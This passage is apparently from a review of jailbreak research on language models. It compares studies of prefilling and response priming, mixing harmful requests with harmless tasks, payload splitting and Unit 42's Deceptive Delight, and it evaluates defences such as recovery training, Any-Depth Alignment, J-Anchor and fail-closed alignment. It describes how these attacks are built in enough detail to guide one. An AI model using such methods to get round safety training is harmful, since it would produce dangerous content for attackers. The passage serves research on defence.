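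Later experiments on small and medium-sized models gave similar results, though success rates varied widely. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 49.6% across five models after prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, before the researchers applied their own defence. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) used AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, and its best single prefill succeeded on 77.1% of them with a Llama model but only 23.1% with a Gemma model. A prefill's success evidently depends a good deal on how the developer trained the model.

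### What happens inside the model

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested small open models and found evidence that an agreeable opening gets them to comply without hiding the harm in the request. Prefilling Qwen2.5-1.5B with a three-word phrase of agreement reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the end of the user's message and scores the request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The harmful requests that the model went on to answer scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

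The prefill could not have changed the score, because the probe reads a point in the text before the prefill and this kind of model processes text from left to right. But the score does show that the model had registered the request as harmful and answered anyway. When Kwon used a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and was somewhat more likely to refuse those with higher scores. The score predicted refusal only moderately well (between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance), but this suggests that harm in the request makes refusal more likely, an agreeable opening makes it less likely, and a strong opening usually outweighs the harm.

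Kwon also tested where in the reply this happens by artificially adding the internal signal for "harmful" while the model was writing. The test covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal over the first half of that stretch brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout. Refusals were only 6% when the signal was added over the second half at double strength, and 9% when it was added at the first token alone. One token is therefore too few, but the opening's influence seems to be settled within about a dozen, which agrees with the divergence Qi's team measured.

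A language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefill, which raised refusals by 21 percentage points in the safety-trained model. In a base model, the same block cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. The base-model test is the most informative because that model had no safety training for the prefill to override. Most of the prefill's effect therefore probably comes from ordinary text prediction, as Wei's team had proposed, although Kwon found signs of a smaller effect specific to safety-trained models.

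These results come from one independent researcher, who used a list of stock phrases to identify refusals and ran most of the tests of mechanism on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The basic effect was weaker but still present in larger models. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% on a model with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% on one with 14 billion.

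### Prefilling on recent models

Two large studies from early 2026 tested whether newer models still have this weakness. Struppek and colleagues evaluated 50 open-weight models. Their main test had 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 types of prefill, with five variants of each. They counted an attack as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply substantially helpful.

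The best single type of prefill for each model had a success rate ranging from 74% on GLM-4.7 to over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the "Instruct" version of Qwen3-Next. The rate approached 100% for nearly all the large recent models when success with any of the 23 types counted. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant, at 75%. Model size made little difference in most families.

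The success criterion favors the attacker. A type of prefill succeeds on a request if any of its five variants does, and the figures near 100% allow 115 attempts per request. To separate the effect of prefilling from that of repeated attempts, the team also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, so prefilling accounts for only a small part of its near-perfect rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused much more consistently without a prefill, so prefilling made a real difference to their results.

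A prefill that promised help in general terms succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across six models, while one that named the subject of the request succeeded 47.1% of the time. This fits the statistical account, since a vague offer of help can lead into many things, including a harmless alternative, and naming the subject leaves fewer options. The low rate for general promises also suggests that recent large models are harder to sway with a bare "Sure", which was enough for nearly every request in Kwon's small models.

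In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested how the position of the dictated text affects 32 open models from 13 families. For each harmful request, they wrote a short passage in the style of a model starting to think about how to fulfil it. The passage raised the average success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's message, and by 35 to 41 points when placed at the start of the model's reply. The most extreme case was Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, which went from 0.6% to 96.5%.

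The same words were placed either before or after the special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Li and colleagues argue that safety training teaches a model to scrutinize text before those markers but gives it little practice in scrutinizing text after them. They also offer a mathematical proof that placing the words after the markers is more effective, but the proof assumes that the model gives nearly all its attention to the latest tokens, which already implies most of the conclusion.

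The Huawei team then tried the attack on commercial models from late 2025, and the results varied widely. On AdvBench, the attack raised the success rate from under 2% to 60% on DeepSeek V3.2 and 76% on Gemini 3 Pro, and from under 1% to 84% on Gemini 3 Flash. (The 84% is listed under Gemini 3 Flash in the paper's table but attributed to Gemini 3 Pro in its text.) The rate reached only 3.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed at 0.2% on GPT-5.2.

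Anthropic's interface let users prefill Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model's low figure suggests that a developer can largely protect a model, or the service around it, against at least this kind of opening. The low figure for GPT-5.2 is harder to interpret. The team used the same message format, but OpenAI's interface may have treated the opening as a finished earlier reply, in which case the 0.2% doesn't measure prefilling.

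### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, which complicates both the attack and the scoring. In its main tests, Struppek's team put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. Several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, then typically wrote the harmful material in the reasoning and refused in the final answer. The team counted these cases as successes because the material was often well organized and anyone running the model could read it.

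Li's team also counts harmful reasoning. Across nine reasoning models under the stronger version of the reply-opening attack, 32.5% of replies contained harmful text somewhere, but only 16.6% had a harmful final answer. Some of the difference may come from judging errors. The team noticed that its judge model sometimes marked plain refusals as unsafe, and tried to reduce the problem by taking the majority of nine verdicts.

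Reasoning seems to help a model recover. In the Huawei tests, models in reasoning mode were on average somewhat less safe than models that answered at once when there was no attack, partly because they discussed harmful details before refusing. But under the stronger reply-opening attack, they were 5.8 percentage points safer. Reasoning gives the model more opportunities to reconsider, which in the invented example would mean a higher chance of turning back.

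GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, shows both the benefit of reasoning and its limits. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the model's reasoning, they succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with every type of prefill available. When they bypassed the reasoning stage and prefilled the final answer, they succeeded on at least 99%. Li's team saw the same pattern at lower levels, succeeding on 0% of AdvBench requests with reasoning and 35.2% without it. Their lower figures are unsurprising, since they used a few fixed formulas while Struppek's team had 115 tries per request. Bypassing the reasoning also left the attacker with a less capable model, whose score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 points, depending on the prefill.

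### From writing the opening to asking for it

Almost all of this evidence since 2023 concerns prefilling, whereas a model that is only asked for an opening can decline to write it. Leaving aside replies that turn harmful without the requested opening, the probability that priming succeeds has two factors:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{model writes the opening}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{opening}).$$

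Prefilling sets the first factor to 1, so experiments on prefilling are mainly evidence about the second. Priming, by contrast, can fail completely if the first factor is small. The zero for Claude v1.3 in Wei's tests would make sense if the model declined to write the opening.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on AdvBench and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests. In one condition the user's message asked for an agreeable opening, and in another the researchers placed an opening in the reply themselves.

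| Model and test set | Opening requested in the message | Opening placed in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MaliciousInstruct | 4% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MaliciousInstruct | 3% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | 3% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, AdvBench | 4% | 38% |

Taken at face value, the first row implies that Llama-3-8B wrote the requested opening in about 6% of cases, since 6% of 69% is roughly 4%. Wang and colleagues say that safe models have learned not to follow such an instruction when they detect a harmful request.

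The true gap is probably smaller than the one in the table, because the two conditions seem to have differed in wording as well as position. For the requested opening, the paper describes earlier attacks that ask for short phrases of general agreement, but the openings the team placed in the reply were full sentences naming the subject of the request. In the tests by Struppek's team, naming the subject more than doubled the success rate even though the position stayed the same.

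The GPT-3.5 rows may have the same problem as the GPT-5.2 result, because OpenAI's interface could have treated the supplied opening as an earlier reply. Earlier replies can also influence a model, but planting them is a different attack from prefilling. *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this influence by planting mildly harmful replies in conversations with newer commercial models.

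The Huawei study doesn't settle the matter either. It put a passage at the end of the user's message but didn't tell the model to begin its reply with it, so the small effect is weak evidence about priming. When the same team ranked jailbreaks that use only the user's message, on eight recent open models, response priming and refusal suppression were in one of the most effective groups, so models evidently still follow the instruction some of the time. A clean test would use the same opening in both conditions and record how often the model writes it when asked, a rate that none of these studies reports.

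A model can still refuse after starting its reply with the dictated opening. In Wang's experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave the supplied opening and then immediately refused. The researchers attribute this to a separate content filter in OpenAI's service, but a model that had learned to refuse after such an opening would produce the same text.

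## Can a model recover after a bad start?

A model that has begun to answer a harmful request can still stop, and researchers have tried several ways to make it stop more often. Some methods retrain the model. Others work without retraining, by adding software that checks or adjusts the model while it writes. A company that runs its own model can block prefilling more simply by rejecting any request that contains the start of a reply.

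### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, also tried to extend its effect to later tokens. They built training examples in which a reply starts as a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal after an arbitrary number of tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. Ordinary safety training contains almost no examples like these. In the restaurant example, such a reply might read "For the cake you will need 200 grams of I'm sorry, but that recipe is a house secret."

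Each example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training makes the refusal more likely after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. A second set of examples pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own replies $y'$, so that the model keeps its normal behaviour elsewhere. The training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize

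$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term covers only the tokens of the refusal, so the model learns to refuse after a harmful opening without learning to write the opening. Qi's team gave this term a weight of $\alpha=0.2$. They set $k$ to 0 half the time, which amounts to ordinary refusal training, and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100.

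The researchers trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which already had Meta's safety training, on only 256 recovery examples. They then prefilled its replies with the start of a harmful answer, as in their earlier test.

| Tokens prefilled | Harmful replies before recovery training | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

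The training also helped against attacks that it did not imitate. Strings of characters that a program had optimized to make the model begin its reply agreeably succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6% before training. The model seemed only slightly worse on a test of ordinary instructions, where a judge preferred its replies to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

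Later tests found much larger drops in how often some models answer harmless questions that sound harmful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* includes recovery training as a comparison and uses 50 questions from XSTest, a standard set of such questions. Llama-3-8B answered 98% of them before recovery training and 26% after. Gemma-2-2B went from 98% to 40%. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B showed no such drop, but the training barely worked on Gemma-2-9B, reducing the average success rate of six jailbreaks only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

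One of those six attacks is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They belong to the same generation as DAN, so many of them probably tell the model how to begin its response. After recovery training, their success rate was 0.1% or less on four of the five models, but on Gemma-2-9B it fell only from 47.1% to 33.0%. These results are indirect evidence that recovery training helps against priming as well as prefilling, though the jailbreaks combine several tactics and two of the models already resisted nearly all of them before the training.

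### How far into a reply the training reaches

Qi's team tested prefills of up to 40 tokens, well within the range of its training examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer ones. Safe models rarely write long harmful answers, so Zhang's team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a GPT model to misbehave, then cut prefills from its answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens. The team placed the first part of an answer in the target model's reply and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase.

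After a 500-token prefill, the ordinary version of Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time. A version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Training on short prefills therefore helped with longer ones, but the model still failed to refuse about half the requests. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that Zhang's team considered strongly trained to recover, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill.

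An attacker who can supply 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has a good part of it from another source. These tests are therefore more useful for showing whether a model's safety depends on how far into a response it is than for estimating what a real attacker gains. Position also matters without prefilling, because a jailbreak can lead the model to write those 500 tokens itself.

Recovery training also proved easy to undo. Zhang's team trained the recovery-trained Gemma model further on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. After 50 steps, its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens had dropped from 90% to 10%. But Qi and colleagues had earlier found that their recovery-trained model lost less of its safety than the original when they trained both on harmless data. The two results are compatible if later training removes the ability to recover mid-response sooner than the tendency to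 refuse at the start.

### Asking the model again partway through

*Any-Depth Alignment* also proposes a defence that requires no retraining. Chat software marks the start of the model's turn with a short fixed sequence of tokens called the assistant header. In safety training, refusals come directly after this header, so the model is more likely to refuse just after it. Zhang and colleagues insert the header again in the middle of a reply. The model then behaves as though a new turn had started, with any harmful text it has already written included in its input.

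In the first version, which the team calls rethinking, the software pauses at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens. It copies the conversation, inserts the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user receives it and the reply ends. Otherwise the software discards the copy and the original reply continues.

The second version skips the extra writing. The software reads the model's internal activity at the inserted header, a list of numbers $a$, and calculates the probability that the reply is harmful as

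$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}.$$

The team fitted the weights $w$ and $b$ for each model on about 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. This probe correctly classified more than 99.5% of new conversations. Probes that read the last word of the reply did consistently worse, so the header itself seems to elicit the model's assessment.

The signals for harmful and harmless conversations also overlapped right after the user's message and separated only once the model had written more. Kwon's probe had distinguished them well at that early point. The results may differ because Zhang's collection draws on a dataset with many disguised requests, whose purpose may first show in the reply.

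On Gemma-2-9B with a 500-token prefill, rethinking brought the refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, and the probe brought it to nearly 100%. The probe kept the rate near 100% on every open model at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It also reduced the average success rate of four automated jailbreaks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. Rethinking works less well on models with weaker safety training because it relies on the model to write the refusal. On Claude Sonnet 4, it restored the refusal rate to more than 95%.

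The probe adds about 25 milliseconds per check, roughly the time the model takes to write one token. Some harmful text may reach the user before a check stops the reply. In Zhang's own tests, the probe rarely stopped a harmless reply, wrongly flagging 0.4% of Gemma-2-9B's replies to XSTest.

### Keeping the first reaction

False alarms were more common on newer models. *J-Anchor*, a paper from the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, compares both versions of Any-Depth Alignment with a new defence on models that include Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The main attack prefilled replies with a short fixed opening. Without a defence, it succeeded 54% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the set of requests. All three defences reduced that to below 10%. The table gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that each model refused when it was not under attack.

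| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 40.8% | 37.6% | 48.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 8.4% | 60.4% | 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 7.6% | 16.0% | 6.4% |

Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully than their own when they compare the two. But the probe's good result on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the researchers implemented it properly and that it transfers poorly to some newer models.

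J-Anchor is based on measurements of two signals inside a model during a prefill. One is associated with words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other with words for harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". The researchers found these signals with the Jacobian lens, a recent technique that estimates how a model's activity at an intermediate stage will affect the words it is likely to produce. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal was as low as it is for a harmless request, but the harm signal was still detectable. This agrees with Kwon's finding that a prefilled model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

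The defence records both signals at the assistant header, before the model has read any of the prefill. It expresses each as a score $z$, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. If the scores are low, the software does nothing for the rest of the reply. If they are high enough, it sets a target for the refusal signal:

$$z^{\star}=\rho\,\max(z_{\text{refusal}},\,z_{\text{harm}}).$$

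If a request scores 1 for refusal and 2 for harm, and $\rho$ is 3, the target is 6. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.5 after twenty tokens of prefill, J-Anchor adds 5.5 standard deviations of the refusal signal to the model's activity. It does this for several refusal signals at many layers. Once the model is writing freely, J-Anchor intervenes only where a signal falls below its original level. Because the researchers set $\rho$ to 2 or 3, the target is well above where the model started, although they describe the method as restoring refusal.

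With a 500-token prefill, J-Anchor cut the attack success rate on the three models in the table from between 83% and 94% to 2.5% or less. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the rate was 11.5% for one set of requests. Scores on two sets of mathematics problems stayed close to the originals. For both Qwen models, the researchers switched off the mode in which the model reasons before answering.

In a control experiment, the researchers made the same kind of correction in random directions instead of along the refusal signals. On Llama-3.1-8B, this helped only a little, reducing the success rate of fixed prefills from 65.2% to 49.5%. On Gemma 4, it reduced the rate from 82.7% to 0.3%, making it about as effective as J-Anchor. Disturbing Gemma 4 in almost any direction was evidently enough to stop the harmful answer, so its results are weak evidence that refusal signals matter specifically.

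J-Anchor also depends on the model recognizing the request as harmful before the reply begins. The experiments used plainly worded requests, which a model can reasonably be expected to recognize. A user who disguised the request and also dictated how the reply opens might never trigger the defence.

### Giving refusal more than one route

*Fail-closed alignment* is named after systems that deny access when a part breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. Ordinary safety training does the opposite, according to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. In each model tested, removing a single direction in the internal activity was enough to disable most refusals. Six different jailbreaks all weakened activity along that direction.

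Their training method removes the direction on purpose and makes the model learn to refuse without it. It then finds the direction that the model has come to rely on instead, removes both, and trains again, for ten rounds. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span everything found so far, the method replaces each internal state $a$ on harmful requests with

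$$a-QQ^{\top}a,$$

which is the same state with those components taken out. On harmless requests it leaves the internal state alone and penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions. The removal takes place only during training, so the finished model has all its routes to refusal available at once. When the researchers removed all ten directions from the finished Llama-3-8B, it still gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests. A version that had lost only the newest direction in each round went up to 97%.

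The main evaluation uses jailbreaks in the user's message, so it is more relevant to priming than to prefilling. Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the average success rate of six attacks fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The online jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 succeeded at most 1.2% of the time on any model. The weakest result was on Gemma-2-9B, where an attack that reverses a request's word order still worked 21.5% of the time. For comparison, the average attack success rate with recovery training was 11.1%, mostly because it failed on Gemma-2-9B.

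Models also refused fewer harmless requests after fail-closed training than after recovery training. The five models answered an average of 92% of the XSTest questions before any extra training, 80% after fail-closed training and 59% after recovery training. Some of this gap probably comes from the training data, because fail-closed training included 200 other XSTest questions, while Qi's recipe for recovery training used only ordinary instructions as harmless examples. Anyone using recovery training could add similar questions to remove this difference. On a conversation test scored out of 10, the models fell from 6.6 to 6.3 after fail-closed training and to 4.9 after recovery training.

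### Letting the model start badly in private

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a harmful start is part of the procedure. The model first summarizes, in one to five sentences, the answer it would give. It then checks the summary against a list of safety policies before writing the reply that the user sees. The reasoning is that a jailbreak can hide the purpose of a request much more easily than the purpose of the answer. For example, if a customer asked in a riddle for the plum cake recipe, the restaurant's chatbot might not recognize the request, but it would recognize a draft that listed plums, flour and quantities.

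Cao and colleagues built about 80,000 training examples. For the harmful ones, they used an "uncensored" model, trained on data with the refusals removed, to write the intended answers. Another model then summarized these answers, and a third explained which policy each summary broke. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these examples. In a separate version, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for safe summaries, safe final replies and helpful answers to harmless questions.

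On the Llama model, the average attack success rate over seven kinds of jailbreak and the plain request was about 50% before training, 10% after training on the examples and under 1% with reinforcement learning. The classifier that judged these replies had also supplied the safety reward, which could have made the last figure too low, but two other judges gave similarly low rates. Cao and colleagues also tested prefilling and report that the example-trained model consistently did better than both the original and a model trained on an older safety dataset.

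Unusually, the models became more willing to answer harmless questions. Llama's rate of acceptable answers on XSTest rose from 93.6% to 97.2%, and to 99.2% with reinforcement learning. But its average score across tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 59.8%, or to 57.6% with reinforcement learning. The extra text also slowed Qwen, which took 77 seconds rather than 58 on a set of mathematics problems, although a variant that skips the check on ordinary questions avoided most of the delay.

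To test whether the draft matters, the team trained another model on the same requests, but had it check the request instead of a draft. Averaged over two jailbreaks, that model gave unsafe replies about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 7% for the model that drafted first. Drafting helps, but most of the benefit seems to come from having the model reason about the policies at all.

The draft itself may be harmful. A company can hide it from users, as many already hide their models' reasoning, but someone who runs the model privately can read it. Reinforcement learning reduced this problem by making the drafts safer. Someone who controls the reply could also skip the draft and the check by prefilling the final answer. Struppek's team bypassed the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B in much the same way.

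### Refusing to accept a prefill

A company that serves a model over the internet can block prefilling altogether, because its own software assembles the text the model reads. OpenAI already blocked it in 2025. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered prefilling to give developers more control over replies, and Zhang and colleagues could still test prefills on Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Anthropic now blocks prefilling for some of its models.

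The restriction takes a useful tool away from honest developers, and it does nothing about response priming, which needs only an ordinary message.

Rejecting prefills can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the files also runs the software that assembles the text, with no company in between. Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor have the same limitation, since both are extra code that runs alongside the model. Zhang's team says that a user who controls the software can switch off their method's checks, and recommends the method for services that the operator controls.

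Recovery training, fail-closed alignment and answer-then-check training change a model's weights, so a downloaded model includes them, and a user has to change the model to remove them. Qi's team found that its recovery-trained model remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples. The team also designed a training objective that keeps the first five tokens of a reply close to the safe model's predictions. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests with this objective and 88.9% without it. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose the objective on its customers, but someone training a downloaded copy has no reason to use it.

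Fail-closed training offers some resistance to one kind of tampering that takes fewer resources, in which the user finds and deletes the model's main refusal direction. Across four models and two ways of finding the direction, the original models gave harmful answers to about 75% of requests after the deletion, compared with 12% for models given recovery training and 2.5% for models given fail-closed training.

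## Why can a harmful request pass when it is mixed with harmless ones?

A model may refuse a harmful request sent on its own but answer it when it appears in a list of harmless tasks. Wei and colleagues attribute this to "mismatched generalization". Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow requests in many forms that safety training didn't cover. When a harmful request arrives in one of those forms, the model can still understand it, but its training to refuse may not extend to that form.

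Their clearest example is Base64. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read it in pre-training, and its safety training probably included few harmful requests written that way. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand the encoded messages, so it gave almost no harmful answers to them. A more capable model can be easier to attack because safety training has to cover every skill the model gains.

Wei's team put both forms of topic splitting in this category and tested them on the same 32 requests it had used for response priming. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

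| Message | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Request inside the second of three harmless tasks | 44% | 47% | 25% |
| Request after one harmless task, which the user then cancels | 19% | 0% | 19% |
| Request together with three short poems | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| Request with its key terms divided | 34% | 59% | 9% |

### Harmless tasks as distractors

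The most successful distractor message listed several requests and made the harmful one part of a harmless one. In the restaurant example, the customer would ask for a motto, an essay on orchards that turns to the plum cake recipe in its second sentence, and a packing list. Because the recipe is part of the essay, the model can't leave it out without failing at the essay too.

The other two versions suggest that this detail matters. The message with three poems had as many harmless tasks but asked for the forbidden answer as a separate item in prose, and it succeeded on only 4 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and Claude. The version with a cancelled task never worked on Claude, which gave harmful answers to 15 requests when they were inside the essay. Once the user has cancelled the harmless task, the reply has to start with the forbidden answer, and safety training has the most effect at the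 start of a reply.

Wei and colleagues didn't design these messages as a controlled comparison, and the messages differ in several ways. Still, the results make it unlikely that harmless tasks help a harmful request pass merely by being present.

### Dividing the telltale term

Payload splitting comes from attacks on ordinary software. An attacker breaks malicious code into parts that a security program will not recognize, and the computer puts them back together. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, adapted the method after noticing that models followed instructions well enough to behave a little like programming languages. ChatGPT could store pieces of text under different names, join them and act on the result. One of the paper's harmless demonstrations splits a request into "Write a Twitter thread" and "on inflation".

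Kang's team is usually credited with the technique, but *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) cites a 2022 source for it under the name "fragmentation concatenation attack". *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) describes another version that puts the fragments in images of text.

The team wrote 25 scenarios in which someone might misuse ChatGPT or a related model, including hate speech, conspiracy theories and phishing. They counted a scenario as a success if the message got past OpenAI's input filter, its output filter and the model's own tendency to give a useless reply. Thirteen scenarios passed with no attack at all. Payload splitting succeeded in 11 of the 12 that OpenAI's defences had originally blocked, which is 92% of a small sample.

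The researchers also wrote the messages themselves, taking up to nine attempts at each. In the printed examples, they ask the model to imitate an imaginary model with no filters, so these attacks combine a persona with splitting. They could get past the defences in all 12 blocked scenarios just by misspelling words or using synonyms, which suggests that the filters of early 2023 relied heavily on particular words. OpenAI blocked many of the specific messages after the researchers reported them, but modified versions still worked.

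In Wei and colleagues' version, GPT-4 picked out the words in each request that a content filter should flag, and the researchers split those words into fragments for the target model to join. This was the most successful single technique on Claude v1.3, ahead of Base64 and the distractors. It did much worse on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers take as a sign that the weaker model couldn't follow such a complicated message.

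That is probably only part of the reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a harmless question correctly when the team sent it in the same format, so it could join the fragments at least some of the time. It also refused 17 of the 32 harmful requests outright, while 12 of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of splitting either. The message also included a worked example with a harmless question about the moons of Jupiter, an instruction not to write out the joined request, and a label that the reply had to begin with. The label is a mild form of response priming, and the instruction kept the complete term out of the reply as well as the message. Kang's messages instead included an instruction to write the joined text first.

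### Deceptive Delight

In October 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Deceptive Delight*, a much larger test of a harmful topic placed among harmless ones. The attack it describes takes two or three messages. In the restaurant example, the customer would first ask for a story that connects a wedding, the recipe for the plum cake and a reunion of old friends. The second message would ask for more detail on each of the three, and an optional third would ask for more about the cake.

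The team wrote 40 unsafe topics in six categories, including violence and harassment. It prepared five versions of the attack for each topic and ran each version five times on each of eight models, for a total of 8,000 cases. A model scored the replies, and a case counted as a success only if the reply got at least 3 out of 5 for both harmfulness and quality. The average success rate was 64.6%, compared with 5.8% when the team sent the unsafe topics directly.

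Unit 42 did not name the models. It also switched off their usual content filters to test the models' own training, so the 64.6% is not an estimate of the success rate on a filtered service. All 8,000 cases come from the same 40 topics, and success varied considerably between categories, with violence near the top for most models and sexual content and hate much lower. A different set of topics could easily have changed the average by several percentage points.

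It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the harmless topics. The attack puts all the topics in a story, which is a tactic in its own right, and escalates over several messages. The success rate was usually highest after the third message, which asks only about the unsafe topic, though the harmless topics may have helped to introduce it earlier. A control could use the same story and follow-up questions without the two harmless topics, but Unit 42 compared its attack only with direct requests.

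Unit 42 later tested the method on newer models. Its *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports "significant bypass rates" against DeepSeek's models for three techniques, including Deceptive Delight. This shows that the attack still worked, but the same team ran both tests, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Does the number of harmless items matter?

Unit 42 varied the number of harmless topics and found that using more than two didn't necessarily help the attack, although more topics should presumably distract a model more if distraction is why the attack works.

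Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, studied the number of added harmless tasks more systematically. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and combined each with one to five ordinary language tasks, such as translating a sentence. For each request and each number of added tasks, the model Qwen3-32B wrote 20 messages, each combining the request and the tasks into one coherent query. The researchers sent these messages to several small open models and kept a running count of the requests for which at least one message had succeeded.

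| Harmless tasks added | Messages tried per request | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3% | 0% |
| One | 21 | 86% | 35% |
| Up to five | 101 | 96% | 73% |

The researchers compared 20 messages with one, so the jump from 3% to 86% does not prove that a single harmless task is enough. If each of the 20 messages had an independent 9.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time. The later gains have the same problem, because each additional task also added 20 attempts.

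The rewriting matters at least as much as the added task. In the examples Tian and Tandon give, the model that wrote the messages also gave the user an innocent reason for asking, such as academic research, and sometimes softened the request. A fair baseline would be 20 rewritten versions of each harmful request with no task added. Without it, the experiment shows that these small models are easy to get past with 20 varied attempts, but gives little evidence of why.

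For several of the models, replies also tended to carry out the harmful task less fully as the number of tasks in a message increased, which made them less useful to the attacker. An attacker who adds a lot of harmless material may get a reply that mostly addresses that material.

### Is it attention?

Pavlova and colleagues give two explanations for why topic splitting works, without measurements to support either. In their list of definitions, they write that it "exploits model attention". In the main text, they write that the harmless requests make the message look as though it follows the rules.

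In the attention mechanism, each earlier token $i$ receives a score $s_i$, and the weight that sets its influence on the next step is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The attention weights add up to 1, so extra tokens always take some weight from the others. If a message has five telltale tokens and 100 harmless ones, all with equal scores, the telltale tokens get about 5% of the weight. If their scores are 5 higher than the rest, they get about 88%, because the weights grow exponentially with the scores. How much attention harmless text draws away therefore depends on the scores the model has learned to give. A large model also performs this calculation many times in parallel, with different scores each time.

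Unit 42 uses "attention" more loosely. It compares a model's limited "attention span" to a person's working memory and suggests that the model overlooks the unsafe part of a complicated text. Unit 42 offers this as the idea behind the attack but did not test it. The messages in the attack are also short, and models routinely handle texts many times longer.

Both versions have a more basic problem because, when the attack works, the model has read the harmful request closely enough to answer it. If the model had overlooked the request, it would have left it out of the reply, and the attack would have failed. Inattention could explain the result only if it made the model worse at recognizing harm but not at following the instruction, but this would restate what happened without explaining it.

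Blocking attention to the harmless tasks in a mixed message, as Kwon did with a prefill, could settle part of this question. If refusals came back, the tasks would be suppressing them through attention, and if not, there must be another explanation.

### Three other explanations

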